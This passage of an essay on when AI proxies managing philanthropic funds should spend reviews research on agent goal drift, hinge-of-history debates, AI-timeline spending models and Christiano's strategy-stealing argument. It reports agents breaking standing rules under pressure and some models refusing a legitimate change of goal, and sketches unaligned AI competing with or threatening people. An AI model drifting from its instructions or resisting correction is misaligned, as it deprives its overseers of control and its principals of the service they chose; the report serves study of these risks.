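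These results complicate the idea of restarting an original copy. The model did not change in any of these tests. The drift came from the record the agent was reading, so exact copying would not have prevented it. A fresh copy starts without that record, but to manage a fund it has to learn what its predecessor did. Giving it only a list of the holdings and the original instructions might be safer.

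Long-running agents also need to shorten their records. Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents built on seven models never broke a standing rule while they had the full text, but did so in 30% of cases after software had summarised the record. So an AI proxy's founding terms should be stored separately from any record that software can summarise.

An agent can also drift more readily toward some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a series of 12 tasks, with a rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. In one test, GPT-5 mini had to favour speed over an extra security check. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security instead, it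 drifted little.

Saebo and colleagues suggest that agents more readily break rules that conflict with values they learned in training. Proxies built on the same model might therefore all drift from a founder's purposes in the same way. Splitting a fund among ten of them would then give much less protection than splitting it among ten independent boards.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which AI agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. This looks more like a small chance of suddenly losing the fund than like gradual drift.

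None of these experiments gives a yearly rate for the model. The agents completed 64 simulated quarters, or 16 years of investing, in a single session. The goals were simple, the pressure was often unusually persistent, and the tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The experiments do show that an agent can keep its goal in one test and lose it after a small change in the conditions.

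### Keeping a mistake

Better resistance to drift is not always good for the people a fund should help. In an emergency-room test, Menon and colleagues instructed an agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and pressured it to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would count as drifting, though many people would think it had done the right thing.

The same study tested whether agents would accept a legitimate change of goal. After 15 quarters, the researchers changed the agents' instructions from seeking profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A proxy that behaved this way would not serve people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

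A founder can compare the risk of drift with the risk of preserving a mistake. Suppose a human board would drift as in the earlier example, leaving the fund doing 68% as much good after a century. A perfectly faithful AI would keep 100% if the founder's purpose was sound, but only 20% if it contained a serious mistake that the board would have corrected. The AI is the better choice if the chance of such a mistake is below about 40%. A founder who wants to fund malaria treatment may be confident that it is, but one who writes detailed instructions about what a good society looks like should be much less confident, because many moral views that people held confidently in 1826 seem wrong today.

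Preserving a purpose exactly also limits what a fund can gain from later knowledge. A holder that can't change its purpose can still learn better ways to achieve it, but it can't correct a mistaken purpose. The founder could instead have the AI preserve a procedure, such as asking living people what the money should be for and following their answer within stated limits. The AI would follow the procedure exactly, but the people it asks could drift from the founder's purpose, and the founder would again depend on their judgement.

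## Whether a decisive period can be recognised in time

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity's powers were growing so fast that the next few centuries would be its "most dangerous and decisive period", and that if people acted wisely, their descendants might spread through the galaxy. If some periods matter this much more than others, a patient funder has a reason to save her money for them, or to spend it now if the present is one of them.

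### The case that the present is not special

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the present is probably not the most influential time. He measures a time's influence by how much good a donor can expect to do by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it. That expectation depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, did not live at an influential time in this sense.

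His first argument is about probability. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential of them, before looking at any evidence, is one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the person is in that group as if they are not. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a ratio of about three, and the arguments about future technology are much less rigorous than a trial.

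MacAskill thinks people who seem to be living at the hinge of history should first suspect their own reasoning, because nearby events always look important. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the neighbouring states and called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unite China, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

MacAskill also argues from history. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the world would have done better to leave her money to people alive today. She probably believed that witches could summon storms, and she held moral views that most people now reject. Donors in 1920 and 1970 would also have done better to leave their money to people today, though this is less clear. If knowledge keeps improving, later people will use money better than donors can now.

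He accepts that the present is unusual because the economy is growing so fast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be temporary, and people are more likely to invent a decisive technology while it lasts. But fast growth could continue for centuries, so a donor cannot use this argument to decide whether to spend now or in 2126.

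### Replies about the starting probability

Toby Ord proposed a different starting point, a Jeffreys prior, which is a standard way to set the probability of an event whose rate is unknown. If the event has not happened in 2,000 centuries, this prior gives it about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening in the next one. That probability is small, but ordinary evidence can overcome it. MacAskill objects that the result depends heavily on whom one counts, and that the same method would imply that the most influential people lived in the past.

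Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version assumes humanity survives and settles other stars, while Parfit's hinge was a time when survival was in doubt. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions and counting those alive now, the starting probability should be the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

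From that starting probability, reaching one in ten takes a ratio of about 8,600 instead of many trillions, which is still a lot for informal arguments to support. The starting probability is higher only because humanity might end soon, and a donor who has included that risk in her discount rate should not count it again as a reason to spend.

Mogensen also questions the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values for the better as spending. If much of what people did in 1600 worked by shaping later generations, their time looks uninfluential partly because of how MacAskill defines "influential".

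### How AI changed MacAskill's view

By 2025 MacAskill had moved some way towards Parfit. Part of the transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview that year is headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". In the interview, he contrasted the "outside view", which relies on base rates and long-run trends, with the "inside view", which reasons from how a particular thing works. He had informally compared the two since writing his sceptical piece, and thought the inside view had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

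He wished he had kept a more formal record. An informal one can easily overrepresent successes. He also said that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, do not share many of his views.

Unlike the argument from economic growth, his new argument about AI singles out a particular decade. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects unusually large progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years. But rapid progress does not mean that a donor can do an unusual amount of good, because she also needs something useful to fund.

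In January 2026 MacAskill and Mia Taylor considered this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compared three cases, in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some people argue that donors should concentrate on the earliest date, because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. MacAskill and Taylor reply that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would then be. Their estimates of that value, on a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future, were:

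| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are lower mainly because a few people might seize power during a sudden change, and the 2045 figures are lower mainly because China is more likely to lead by then. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers could plausibly achieve the larger reduction. They doubt that funders could, because it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in so short a time. They advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, which fits MacAskill's later advice to save for the intelligence explosion.

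They warn that they might have ranked the three futures differently on another day. Their argument about staff and projects is stronger because it does not depend on that ranking. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, recommends hedging against AI arriving early while also preparing for it to arrive late. One commenter on the post points out that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at late dates is less likely to be useful if AI arrives early.

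### Noticing, hiring and spending

Saved money helps in a decisive period only if its holder notices the period, has people and projects ready, and spends the money before the period ends. If each of these has an independent 70% chance of happening, all three happen about 34% of the time. To justify the wait, the money must do roughly three times as much good in that period as it would today.

Decisive periods are hard to recognise because they are rare. Suppose that one begins in 1% of years, and that warning signs appear in 80% of those years and in 5% of ordinary ones. When the signs appear, the chance that a decisive period has begun is only 14%. Over 20 ordinary years, there is also a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, which could lead to the fund being spent in an ordinary year. Waiting for stronger signs would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real decisive period.

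As the signs of a decisive period grow stronger, everyone else can see them too. In a reply to a donor's question in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), Jackson Wagner describes the resulting trade-off for AI. Today few people fund the work, but it is hard to tell which work matters. During the transition to AGI, donors will have more money and a clearer view, but many others will be trying to help too. Afterwards, the future may already be out of their control.

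The time available could be short. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the length of the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than four years and 75% that it lasts less than ten. If that gap is the decisive period, a holder who needs a year to start spending has a 25% chance of being too late, and one who needs four years has a 50% chance.

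A shortage of staff and projects can also leave money unspent. Suppose that a field can use $100 million a year well, that this amount can at most double each year, and that it grows only if someone pays for the growth. A holder with $4 billion who starts when a four-year window opens can spend $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million in successive years, leaving $2.5 billion unspent when the window closes. If she had spent $300 million over the two years before the window opened, the field could have used $400 million in the window's first year, and she could have spent the remaining $3.7 billion before it closed.

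This example assumes that only people can do the work, but the AI workers that MacAskill and Davidson expect could let the field grow much faster.

### A window that may close

A holder who thinks she is in a decisive period can use the one-year test, replacing the chance that she loses the fund with the chance that the period ends that year. Suppose her net return is 20% a year and her money does no good after the period ends. If the yearly chance of it ending is 10%, waiting a year is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as spending now. If the chance is 20%, waiting is worth 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times as much, so she should spend now.

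The donor breaks even when the window has about a 17% chance of closing each year, so that it lasts six years on average. With a net return of 5%, the break-even chance is 4.8%, or about 21 years. With the 2.6% net return for cash gifts, it is 2.5%, or about 40 years. So a donor with an ordinary return does better to spend if she expects the window to close within a decade or two.

Money may keep some of its value after the window closes. If it still did a quarter as much good, then with a 20% chance of closing, the expected good from waiting would rise from 0.96 to 1.02 times that of spending now, and she should wait.

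The test can mislead if the chance of closing changes. On Alexander's estimates, the first year of waiting is worth 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times as much as spending now. But after ten years at 20% she would have 6.2 times as much money and a 25% chance that the window was still open, for an expected value of 1.55 times what she has now. To gain from this, she must accept a 75% chance that her money will do nothing and believe that spending late in the window does as much good as spending early. That is unlikely for research on controlling AI, because people need the results before they build the systems.

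### Cook and Corlouer's model of 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast funders should spend to give AGI the best chance of going well. They treated all the funders as one, who has money and builds up stocks of safety research and of influence over AI developers. Let A be the stock of research, B the stock of influence, and a and b the yearly spending on each. With their central estimates,

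yearly change in A = a^0.3 − 0.03A

yearly change in B = c × b^0.2 × B^0.3 − 0.25B.

Doubling a year's spending produces 23% more new research, or 15% more new influence. Research loses half its value in about 23 years, but influence loses half in less than three, for example because a company that listens to the funder falls behind its rivals. The factor c falls over time because more people compete to influence developers.

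As research and influence grow, the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder wants to maximise this chance, averaged over the possible dates of AGI and discounted by 2% a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes. She starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first, eventually slowing to 8.5%.

The table gives the average share of her money that she should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

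| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer also give 6.5% for the last of these, and put actual spending at the time at 3% a year or less. In the hard case, the date matters so much because the curve is S-shaped. If AGI is close, the funder must spend quickly to reach the steep part at all, but if it is far away, she can save until she has enough money to get there.

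Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 date, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 date. When Cook later allowed nearly all the inputs to vary at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, though he ran few simulations.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". One of them, the 20% growth rate, was soon out of date. He based it and the $4 billion on a total of $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of FTX, which collapsed a few weeks after the model came out. Without his money, the same method gives a growth rate of about 6% or 7%. When Cook and Corlouer tried 5%, the best spending rate fell but was still higher than actual spending.

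In the model, research by people outside the funder's control adds nothing, which they call its biggest weakness. They also note that the model includes no new donors and keeps the returns to spending constant, although they write that funders lacked large projects worth funding and people to assess grants. Spending 35% of $4 billion would have meant $1.4 billion a year, about 13 times what Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, two of the largest funders, had together been granting. They suggest that grantmakers could start projects early so that the field can use more money later.

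They also tested a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows when AGI will arrive. Letting her spend 10% of her money in the last six months raised the benefit of the whole plan by 36% and also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. But they assumed that doubling spending so late would produce only about 3.5% more research. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI workers to make money most useful at about that time. A version of the model built on their view would probably favour saving more.

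In October 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2040, 18 years away. By July 2026 the median on its question about the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away. The closest of the table's three columns is now the one that assumed eight years, where the advised rate is 25–35% a year. But the donors, their money and the cost of influence have changed since 2022, so a funder should not adopt those rates without updating the inputs.

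### Dickens's model of 2026

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, asks how fast he should give away the money in his own donor-advised fund. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. The effects of early gifts can compound, while later gifts can be based on better information. If he knew the date of the singularity, he would give an equal amount every year until then, because he doesn't know which of these advantages matters more.

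If it were five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If the two were equally likely, he would plan for each with half his money. He would then give 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With many possible dates, the share of starting wealth to give at time T is

∫ p(t)/t dt, taken over all dates t after T,

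where p(t) is the probability density of the singularity at t.

Dickens uses a median of seven years until a singularity. A donor certain of that date would give about 14% a year, but under Dickens's uncertainty the share is about 20% in the first year and falls afterwards. It starts higher because averaging 1/t, where t is the number of years left, gives extra weight to early dates, as averaging 1/N does for small populations in Mogensen's argument. If the spread of possible dates keeps the same proportions, halving the median doubles the first year's share, so a median of three and a half years implies about 40% and one of 14 years about 10%. Dickens recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, because each year without a singularity is evidence about when one will happen.

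His earlier *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* gave a much lower optimal spending rate, about 3% a year, when the median date of AGI was within a few decades. It counted money left after AGI as useful, whereas his new model treats it as worthless. Cook also wrote in 2025 that he expected capital to be useless after AGI and therefore favoured faster giving. A donor who expects to help people after AGI should give less now than Dickens's new model implies.

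The 2026 model also leaves out slow transitions, investment returns and other people's giving. A reader, OscarD, thought returns were too important to omit, since specialised AI funds might earn 50–100% a year. He supposed that AI and related industries make up 3% of the world's capital and will grow to nearly all of it, a thirtyfold gain in about a decade. That is about 41% a year, below the range he gave, though he thought well-chosen investments could do better. Dickens replied that everyone else can see the funds' past success, so prices probably reflect it already. Dickens assumes a 5% return and says adding it would change his results little.

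This disagreement can change the result of the one-year test. If the chance of a singularity were the same every year, a median of seven years would mean a chance of about 9.4% a year, and a donor who waited a year would need a net return of about 10.4% to break even. With a 5% return, waiting a year is worth 0.95 times as much as giving now. With a 50% return, it is worth 1.36 times as much, if other donors' money does not grow just as fast.

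## What happens to returns and shares when AI systems accumulate

If AI systems come to manage much of the world's wealth, some of them may work for goals that nobody intended. An AI agent that spends its money on people would then compete with systems that may spend nothing. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether people could keep their influence over the future in such a world.

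Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor argued that people could then expect to keep 99% of the influence. Imagine that they form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. Nothing then favours the AI over any one group, so all hundred parties should expect equal shares. This argument works only if each group can copy whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that a group of people can always do this, and that it gains about as much flexible influence as an AI of similar size. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for.

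Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, since an aligned AI can do what its rival does and pay the proceeds to its owners. Other strategies are harder to copy. For example, an AI might gain by helping others who share its goals, and a group can do the same only if its values are at least as common. Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to reason from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to align it, which would leave them with no AI to copy strategies on their behalf.

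### People who have not yet decided

Several of the other failures arise because people need time to work out what they want. They have to stay alive in the meantime, and a rival that needs no living people can threaten them with an engineered plague or the destruction of the ecosystems they rely on. Christiano thinks proxies could, in the extreme, store people and revive them later, though he doubts this will be necessary. People also have to avoid manipulation, because a proxy that serves whatever its owner wants will still serve her if someone has manipulated her. She may not accept the isolation that would protect her judgement.

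People who don't yet know their goals are also worse at making deals. Two AIs with simple, explicit goals can agree on a compromise and pool their resources at once, which undecided people can't do. Christiano suggests that they could still pool their resources and agree on how to vote on their use, or hold a lottery for control of them later.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that if acting early matters, having influence later may not get people most of what they want. He also thought a proxy would compete less well if it respected its owner's present wishes, because the owner will make mistakes that a rival won't. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind, such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company that earns it. The proxy could then choose the strategy, but people would have to trust strategies they may not understand.

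### The cost of spending while a rival saves

Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* describes a simple model of who ends up with the world's resources. Shares never change if everyone reinvests everything, but if some people spend, their share falls until the most patient hold nearly everything. He says the model fits history badly, because the most important resource has been people, and nobody can control the next generation. He expects machine intelligence to bring the world closer to the model, since owners can control machines and what they produce.

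Suppose that people start with 99% and a rival with 1%, and both earn the same return. People spend a share s of their holdings each year, and the rival reinvests everything. After t years, people hold

99 × e^(−st)

times as much as the rival. The return cancels out. The two sides are equal when t = ln 99 / s, which is about 460 years if people spend 1% a year and about 92 years if they spend 5%.

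| People spend each year | Their share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| 5% | 89% | 40% | 0.4% | almost nothing |

These losses come from spending that grows with the fund. Suppose instead that people spend a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of their starting wealth, and that everything earns 5%. A fifth of their wealth pays for this forever, and the other four fifths grow as fast as the rival's holdings. Their share falls from 99% to about 98.8% and stays there. So a proxy can keep a fixed number of people alive and comfortable while losing very little of their share, if the price of doing so doesn't keep rising.

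In a harsher case from Christiano, people devote only a tenth of their resources to the long run and the AI devotes everything. The AI then ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if people decide at the start how much to set aside. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still be very large if people would later wish they had cared more about the long run. If people had set aside half instead of a tenth, they would have kept about 98% of the influence instead of 91%.

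The equal return is also an assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* sets out the argument that returns will be equal because everyone will have AI investment advisers of about the same quality. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects richer investors to keep earning higher returns, because some of the best investments are open only to large private buyers.

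He also points out that growth depends on how much risk an investor takes. If a repeated bet is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it, an investor who stakes a quarter of her money each time typically grows it by about 6% a round. If she stakes half, it typically doesn't grow at all, and if she stakes everything, she soon has nothing. An over-cautious proxy would lose share to a bolder rival even if neither spent anything.

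### When a smaller share does no harm

People's share of wealth can fall while they get much richer. If they earn a 5% return and spend 1% of their holdings each year, their holdings grow 4% a year. By the time the rival catches up, after 460 years, they have about 100 million times what they started with. Their share matters only when they and the rival want the same thing, such as land, political power or military superiority. It stops mattering once no rival, however rich, can take what they hold or outbid them for what they still want.

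A large share doesn't by itself provide that security. Christiano imagines a group with 1% of the influence that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, because it has far more to lose. But he notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing harm, or tax those who save. If the majority spends 1% of its holdings a year, taxes the minority's holdings at 1% and spends the proceeds, the split stays at 99 to 1. It has to do this while it still has the power to enforce the tax.

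Security also depends on whether defending resources is easier than seizing them, which nobody yet knows for advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a talk that good values may be unable to win an open contest with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake, even if people have solved the technical problem of alignment. If he is right, people would need secure claims before they fall far behind.

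### Patient savers lower the return

The share example also assumes that saving doesn't change the return, which is reasonable only for a small fund. In an economy with a fixed number of workers and fixed technology, where capital earns a third of all income, the return on capital might be 10% a year before wear and tear and 5% after. If a fund that owns 1% of the capital doubles its holdings, the return after wear and tear falls from 5% to about 4.9%. If proxies own all the capital and double it, that return falls to 1.3%, because there are no more workers to use the extra machines.

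Ramsey's rule, the formula behind the interest-rate test for AI, gives the long-run return. Without extinction risk, the return is r = ρ + θG, where ρ is savers' impatience and θG reflects the growth of their consumption. With ρ = 3%, θ = 1 and G = 2%, the return is 5%. If most of the saving is done by proxies whose only reason to discount is a 0.5% yearly risk of loss, the return falls to 2.5%. It no longer includes a reward for other people's impatience, and most of what remains only compensates for later people being richer.

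Becker (1980) shows in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* that when households differ in patience, the most patient eventually own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. As the patient accumulate capital, the return falls below what the less patient require for waiting, so the less patient run down their savings. In the long run, the return just compensates the most patient for waiting, so they gain nothing by delaying more of their spending.

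Trammell's argument for long-run investing applies only to funds that are small compared with the market. If patient AI proxies held most of the world's wealth, the reward for waiting would disappear, and each proxy would have a reason to start spending. A proxy that looks only at its own fund could miss this, just as patient funders may all save too much if each assumes the others are impatient.

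In Becker's model, only the most patient people hold capital in the long run. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) shows that less patient people can also hold capital in the long run when new people arrive with no wealth. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can lead to this outcome.

### If machines replace workers

Trammell agrees that saving has pushed returns down in the past, but he expects this to stop once machines can do all the work. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, but another robot that can work by itself is about as useful as the one before. Returns could then stay high however much people save. According to the economist Takashi Hayashi, if the return never falls, households divide into two classes, one whose wealth grows without limit and one whose wealth shrinks towards nothing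 or a subsistence level.

Trammell adds that nobody in such an economy could recover from a spending spree, because there would be no wages to rebuild a fortune from. Spending too early would then be a worse mistake for a proxy than for a donor today, who can usually earn more.

Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks capital income could far exceed wages through saving alone only under an extreme assumption. The return on capital would always have to stay above depreciation plus the compensation savers require for waiting. Making machines better substitutes for workers isn't enough to guarantee that.

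Even in Trammell's account, natural resources eventually become scarce. Their share of world income is about 5% now, and he expects it to rise towards 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though perhaps not for a long time. In a fast-growing economy, this could happen fairly soon. People use roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 117 years. At 5% a year, it would take about 630 years.

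### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that a civilisation that has run out of room to grow should wait more than a trillion years. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, is meant to explain why people see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have expanded early, secured their resources and gone quiet until the universe cools.

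The argument rests on Landauer's limit, the physical law that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Even very efficient computers have to erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its final temperature, roughly 10^30 times lower. A unit of energy saved until then could support up to 10^30 times as much error correction as it could now. Once the cooling ends, a civilisation would have no further reason to wait, so it would not put off spending forever.

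A gain of a factor of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years is a net return of only about one part in 20 billion a year. By the one-year test, waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing the resources is smaller than that. Trammell estimated this chance at half a percent for long-lived institutions, which is about 100 million times the threshold. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a mature civilisation has reduced its risks to a minimum. They add that its members could pause their minds so that the wait felt instantaneous, which would remove impatience but not reduce the risk of loss.

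Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics doesn't require waiting. Hanson, an economist, has argued that donors should invest and give later, but here he argues against delay. The two sides disagree about where a computer can send the disorder, or entropy, it produces when it erases bits. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder.

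Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe is full of matter that can absorb entropy now. A civilisation with one hot object and one cold one can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to erase bits, sending the entropy into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase this way doesn't depend on the temperature of space. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that other ordered systems could be used to erase bits, but thought that making one would usually take work.

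Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, leaving it all at one temperature. The only resource left is then the temperature difference between that matter and the colder sky. If the matter is at 300 kelvin and the sky at 3, the number of bits the civilisation can erase is proportional to 300/3 − 1 − ln(300/3), or about 94. If it waits until the sky is at 0.03 kelvin, that value rises to about 9,990, so it can erase about 106 times as many bits.

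Bennett and colleagues confirmed with Sandberg that they had summarised his argument fairly, but they had to build their own model of it. They say the model leaves out features of the real expanding universe that could undermine both sides. Their result applies to any activity that uses up order, including moving matter around to make art.

### Acquiring and converting

Both papers give a civilisation reasons to acquire resources early. Space is expanding, so probes that leave later can reach less of it. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach matter up to about 13 billion light years away, which totals nearly 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster of galaxies. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year and puts roughly one part in 4.4 billion of the matter out of reach.

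Each year of delay in expanding into space would lose more than the mass of the Milky Way, but that is a tiny fraction of what is available. A century's delay would lose about one part in 44 million, so it would be worth accepting for even a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of losing everything. Christiano similarly concludes that faster expansion matters little, because astronomical events take billions of years and human decisions change the starting date by decades.

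Rivals can make acquiring resources much more urgent. Suppose people's proxies hold 99 units of resources and a hostile AI holds 1, and each can double its holdings every year. If the proxies start two years late, the ratio falls to about 25 to 1 and stays there while both grow equally fast. An early civilisation can also occupy space before later ones reach it. Over about 100 billion years, the expansion of space will carry distant groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, so whatever each civilisation holds by then would be secure from the others.

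Acquiring resources on this scale need not use up much of what people already have. Sandberg and Armstrong had calculated that one solar system's resources would be enough to send probes to almost every solar system in a large part of the visible universe. The share example, in which all spending slows growth, would then no longer apply. People could spend most of their resources without slowing the expansion, as long as they kept enough to defend themselves.

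Conversion has no similar deadline, except for the people who need help now. If Bennett and colleagues are right, a civilisation that has finished acquiring resources gains nothing physically by waiting to use them, and even a small risk of loss is a reason to start using them. The main reason to wait is that people may not yet know what they want. With a 0.1% chance of losing everything each year, waiting a century to think would lose about 10% of the resources on average. The wait is worthwhile if it leads people to use the remaining resources at least 11% better.

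## Rules for when an AI proxy should begin to spend

No published work seems to directly answer when an AI proxy should begin to spend. The nearest discussion, between MacAskill and Davidson for Forethought, is about donors who save for an intelligence explosion, so an answer has to come from the literature on philanthropy. That literature suggests five rules. A proxy could spend a constant share of its stock every year. It could spend everything when the one-year test fails, when its wealth or its share of all wealth reaches a set level, or on a fixed date. It could also spend only when the people it represents ask.

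### Five rules in one scenario

Suppose a proxy's stock could do 100 units of good today. Its net return is 30% a year for ten years, perhaps during an AI boom, then 5% a year for fifty years and 0.5% a year after that. Each year it has a 1% chance of losing everything. By the one-year test it should accumulate for 60 years, because only then does the net return fall below the 1% risk.

| Rule | When the proxy converts | Good done if the stock survives | Expected good |
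|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year, then the rest in year 60 | From the start | 10,560 | 6,010 |
| One-year test | Year 60 | 15,810 | 8,650 |
| Stock reaches 10 times its starting size | Year 9 | 1,060 | 970 |
| Stock reaches 1,000 times its starting size | Year 430 | 100,000 | 1,330 |
| Fixed date, set at year 25 | Year 25 | 2,870 | 2,230 |
| Fixed date, set at year 100 | Year 100 | 19,300 | 7,060 |
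| On request, if people ask in year 30 | Year 30 | 3,660 | 2,710 |

The one-year test does best here, partly because the table counts every unit of good equally, no matter how much the proxy spends in a single year.

Spending a constant share needs the fewest forecasts. At η = 1 the best share equals δ, here 1%, whatever happens to returns, so the proxy only has to estimate its yearly risk. But money spent early misses the years of fast growth. After 60 years of spending 1% a year, the stock is 8,650 units, about 45% smaller than the 15,810 it would have reached without spending, though the spending has produced about 1,900 units of good. The rule is also slow once there is no reason to wait. If the proxy kept spending 1% a year after year 60, about 60% of its stock would still be unspent a century later, and it would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

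The constant share and the one-year test give different answers because they make different assumptions about how quickly the benefit of each extra unit falls as spending rises. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find the rule behind the one-year test in decisions about waiting across economics, biology and machine learning. The best plan is to spend everything when waiting stops being worthwhile if each unit spent does as much good as the last, and to spread the spending out if returns diminish. So a proxy that adds a little money to a large field, such as malaria prevention, can save and then spend everything at once, but one that pays for a family's food has to spend over time.

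The one-year test gives a date in this scenario only because the return falls. Tannira and Bettencourt also work out the case of a reward that starts at nothing and grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. With a 1% yearly risk, the best time to collect it is after 100 years.

The test is sensitive to mistakes near the threshold. If the proxy estimates its yearly risk at 0.4% instead of 1%, it will keep waiting after year 60, because the 0.5% return is still higher than its risk estimate. If it estimates the risk at 6%, it will convert in year 10 and do 1,379 units of good instead of 15,810. It may also be slow to notice that returns have fallen. If its returns vary by 17 percentage points from year to year, like those of a world share index, it would need about 55 years of data to be confident that the average had fallen from 5% to 0.5%. Waiting that long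 would reduce the expected good by about a quarter.

A proxy can easily check whether it has reached a set level of wealth by measuring its own stock, but whoever chooses the level has to guess how far the stock can grow. A target of ten times the starting size is reached in year 9, just before 50 more years of good returns. A target of 1,000 times takes 430 years, and the stock has only a 1.3% chance of lasting that long. If the target is instead a share of the world's wealth, a proxy that holds 1% and waits for 2% never begins to spend if everyone else reinvests at the same return. If ten proxies each wait until they hold 20%, at most five of them can succeed.

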